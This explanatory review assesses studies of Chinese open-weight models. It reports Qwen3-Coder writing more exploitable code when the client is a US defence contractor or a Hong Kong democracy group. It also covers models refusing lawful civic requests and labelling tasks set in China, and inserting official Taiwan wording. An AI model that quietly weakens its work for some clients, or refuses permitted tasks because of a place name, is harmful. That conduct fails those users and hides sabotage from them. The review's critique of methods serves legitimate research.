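Booz Allen, a defence contractor, urges the US government to ban Chinese models, but says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Its results support the broad claim that the client's identity can affect the security of code. They don't confirm CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, because Booz Allen did not test R1 and its main report gives no vulnerability rates for Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

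### Hirundo's study of Qwen3-Coder

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes an experiment by Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models for its customers. Hirundo removed what it calls the "CCP alignment" of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model and tested the code the model wrote before and after the change. The experiment goes further than the other two studies by trying to find out whether the political training causes the difference in security.

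The model repeatedly wrote the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, and only the sentence about the client changed between prompts. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* explains that Hirundo tested the finished apps with BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs ready-made attacks on them. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack worked. This is better than having a language model judge the code, because the client's name doesn't affect how the benchmark tests it.

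The original model had three gaps:

| Comparison | Measure | Result | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable apps | 70% and 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong pro-democracy group and neutral client | Apps that let any user read everyone's private data | Nearly half and about a third | 28% |
| US defence contractor and neutral client, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable apps | 74% and 59% | 27% |

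According to Hirundo's statistical tests, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. But the company chose the web service task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If Hirundo collected new responses after the trial, the gaps for this task could be accurate, but the average gap across all coding tasks would probably be smaller. If the trial responses were included in the final results, even the gaps for this task would be too large.

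Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its political behaviour. On the company's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Luria reports that all three security gaps closed, and concludes that the gaps were in the weights and that removing the alignment closed them.

The first part of this conclusion is reasonable, since changing the weights changed the result. The second part needs more evidence. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the gaps were no longer statistically significant, but they may not have disappeared. For example, the original model could have a gap of 11 points and the modified model a gap of 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first gap would be significant, but the change between them would be 5 points with a standard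 error of 5.7, which could easily be chance. Hirundo would need to test whether the change itself is significant.

Further training of any kind might also have reduced the gaps. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen on ordinary instructions made its political answers more truthful. To test this, Hirundo could train another copy for the same length of time on unrelated material. If that copy kept all three gaps, removing the political behaviour would be the most likely reason they closed in the first copy.

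The anoni.net community, which published the *Measurements* summary, had found no independent replication of Hirundo's study by 1 November 2026. The benchmark and the modified model are public, so anyone can attempt one.

### Is a gap for American clients about censorship?

China's rules on AI content don't mention helping an American company store its users' data, and there is no obvious reason for a Chinese model to treat "US defence contractor" as a forbidden subject. The Hong Kong group is different because the city's democracy movement is among the topics these models most often refuse to discuss.

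Something other than censorship could explain the gap between the two contractors. Text about American defence work mentions particular security standards and older government systems, and a model may imitate these when a prompt mentions such work. It may also add more features for such a client, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Qwen's developers could also have trained it on more or better code written for Chinese companies.

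Part of the difference seems to come from the type of client. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the modified model still wrote significantly more exploitable apps for the US contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as an effect of the type of organisation, and no longer of its country. If so, the words "defence contractor" made the code less secure even after Hirundo had removed most of the model's political behaviour.

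The gap between the American and Chinese contractors shrank when Hirundo trained the model on political behaviour, which is the evidence for a political cause. Booz Allen also found that a Qwen3-Coder model wrote less secure code for an American government client, so two companies with different methods agree on the direction of the effect in this family of models. However, both companies benefit from the finding, and neither has shown that the effect depends on the client being China's rival.

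Adding contractors from France, India and Russia would help separate these explanations. If Qwen wrote worse code only for the American contractor, hostility towards a rival would be more plausible. If all foreign contractors got worse code than the Chinese one, familiarity with Chinese clients would explain the gap better. Running the same prompts on Llama or another American model would show whether such gaps are normal in models without Chinese political training.

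### Labelling texts about protest

Coding tasks can only show the effect of a trigger unrelated to the work. Other tasks require the model to do something neutral with political material, such as sorting messages into categories. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to the same texts when asked to help with a political activity and when asked only to label it.

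Researchers wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful activity on 18 subjects, such as pension reform and minimum wages. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or strike, and half for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. The requests had three versions, set in China, other countries and invented places, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in other countries and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada but directed a user in China to official channels.

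The Chinese models therefore react very strongly to the word "China" when they are asked to help. American models also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about other countries (0%), so Chinese censorship training may not be the only cause of such gaps. The gap was still far larger in the Chinese models.

Liu and colleagues then asked the four Chinese models to label each text by how far it involved organising other people, without helping with the activity. Each model did this under two sets of instructions. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused, and they correctly identified criticism of the government that involved no organising 95.2% of the time. A third of the texts name China, so even if every mistake was on one of those texts, these models labelled at least about 86% of them correctly. They can evidently still make this distinction when the subject is sensitive.

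ByteDance's model, Doubao, by contrast, refused 62 of the 432 labelling requests, and nearly all of these were about organising people in China. If a company used it to sort messages by topic, those about political activity could go unlabelled, even though the model labels most other texts well.

The overall accuracy scores are limited evidence about China. Qwen agreed with the intended label every time, DeepSeek at least 97% of the time and Kimi at least 91%. But these scores cover only 370 of the 432 labels for each model, because Liu and colleagues kept only the texts that all four models had labelled. The 62 missing labels match Doubao's 62 refusals, so the scores leave out most of the texts about organising in China, where a trigger would be most likely to cause mistakes.

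The labelling task was also in Chinese, while the refusal rates above come from requests in English. In Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and other countries was about 42 points smaller, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. The task was easy, and the models did it with reasoning switched off. The result is good evidence that a sensitive country name does not stop these models from understanding a short text, but it doesn't show whether the name would affect a long analysis.

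### Political wording in routine tasks

In its announcement of R1-1776, a decensored version of R1, Perplexity described asking both models how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 responded with the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and did not analyse the share price, while R1-1776 discussed the likely effects on Nvidia.

An investor would want to know that factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips, and what a blockade or sanctions might do to supply. R1 can reason about supply chains, but it gave a canned reply before it reached the financial part of the question. The example shows that a request for business advice can set off the same behaviour as a question about politics. It can't show whether R1 reasons badly about shares, because the answer contains no reasoning about them. Taiwan's status is also central to the question, so this differs from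 writing insecure code for a client who happens to be in Tibet. Perplexity chose the example to promote its own model, and one question is little evidence of how often this happens.

A model can also complete the task but add political wording, which is harder to notice. Ozerov gave models a separate set of tasks that touched on politics only indirectly, and found that some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who asked for a table of sales by region might send it to a customer in Taipei without noticing such a term.

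OpenAI's newest image model also produced this wording, so it is not always a result of Chinese censorship training. The international standard for country codes lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China", and many programs copy their country menus from it, so a model could learn the phrase from ordinary software. To show that censorship training makes the wording more common, researchers would have to compare censored and uncensored versions of one model on the same tasks.

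The software around a model may also affect how it responds to political content. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands, the models usually refused fewer political questions and repeated official positions less often. CrowdStrike gave R1 only a one-line system prompt, which is not how most programmers now use these models. A coding agent might also weaken a trigger's effect on code, but Ozerov did not test the security of code.
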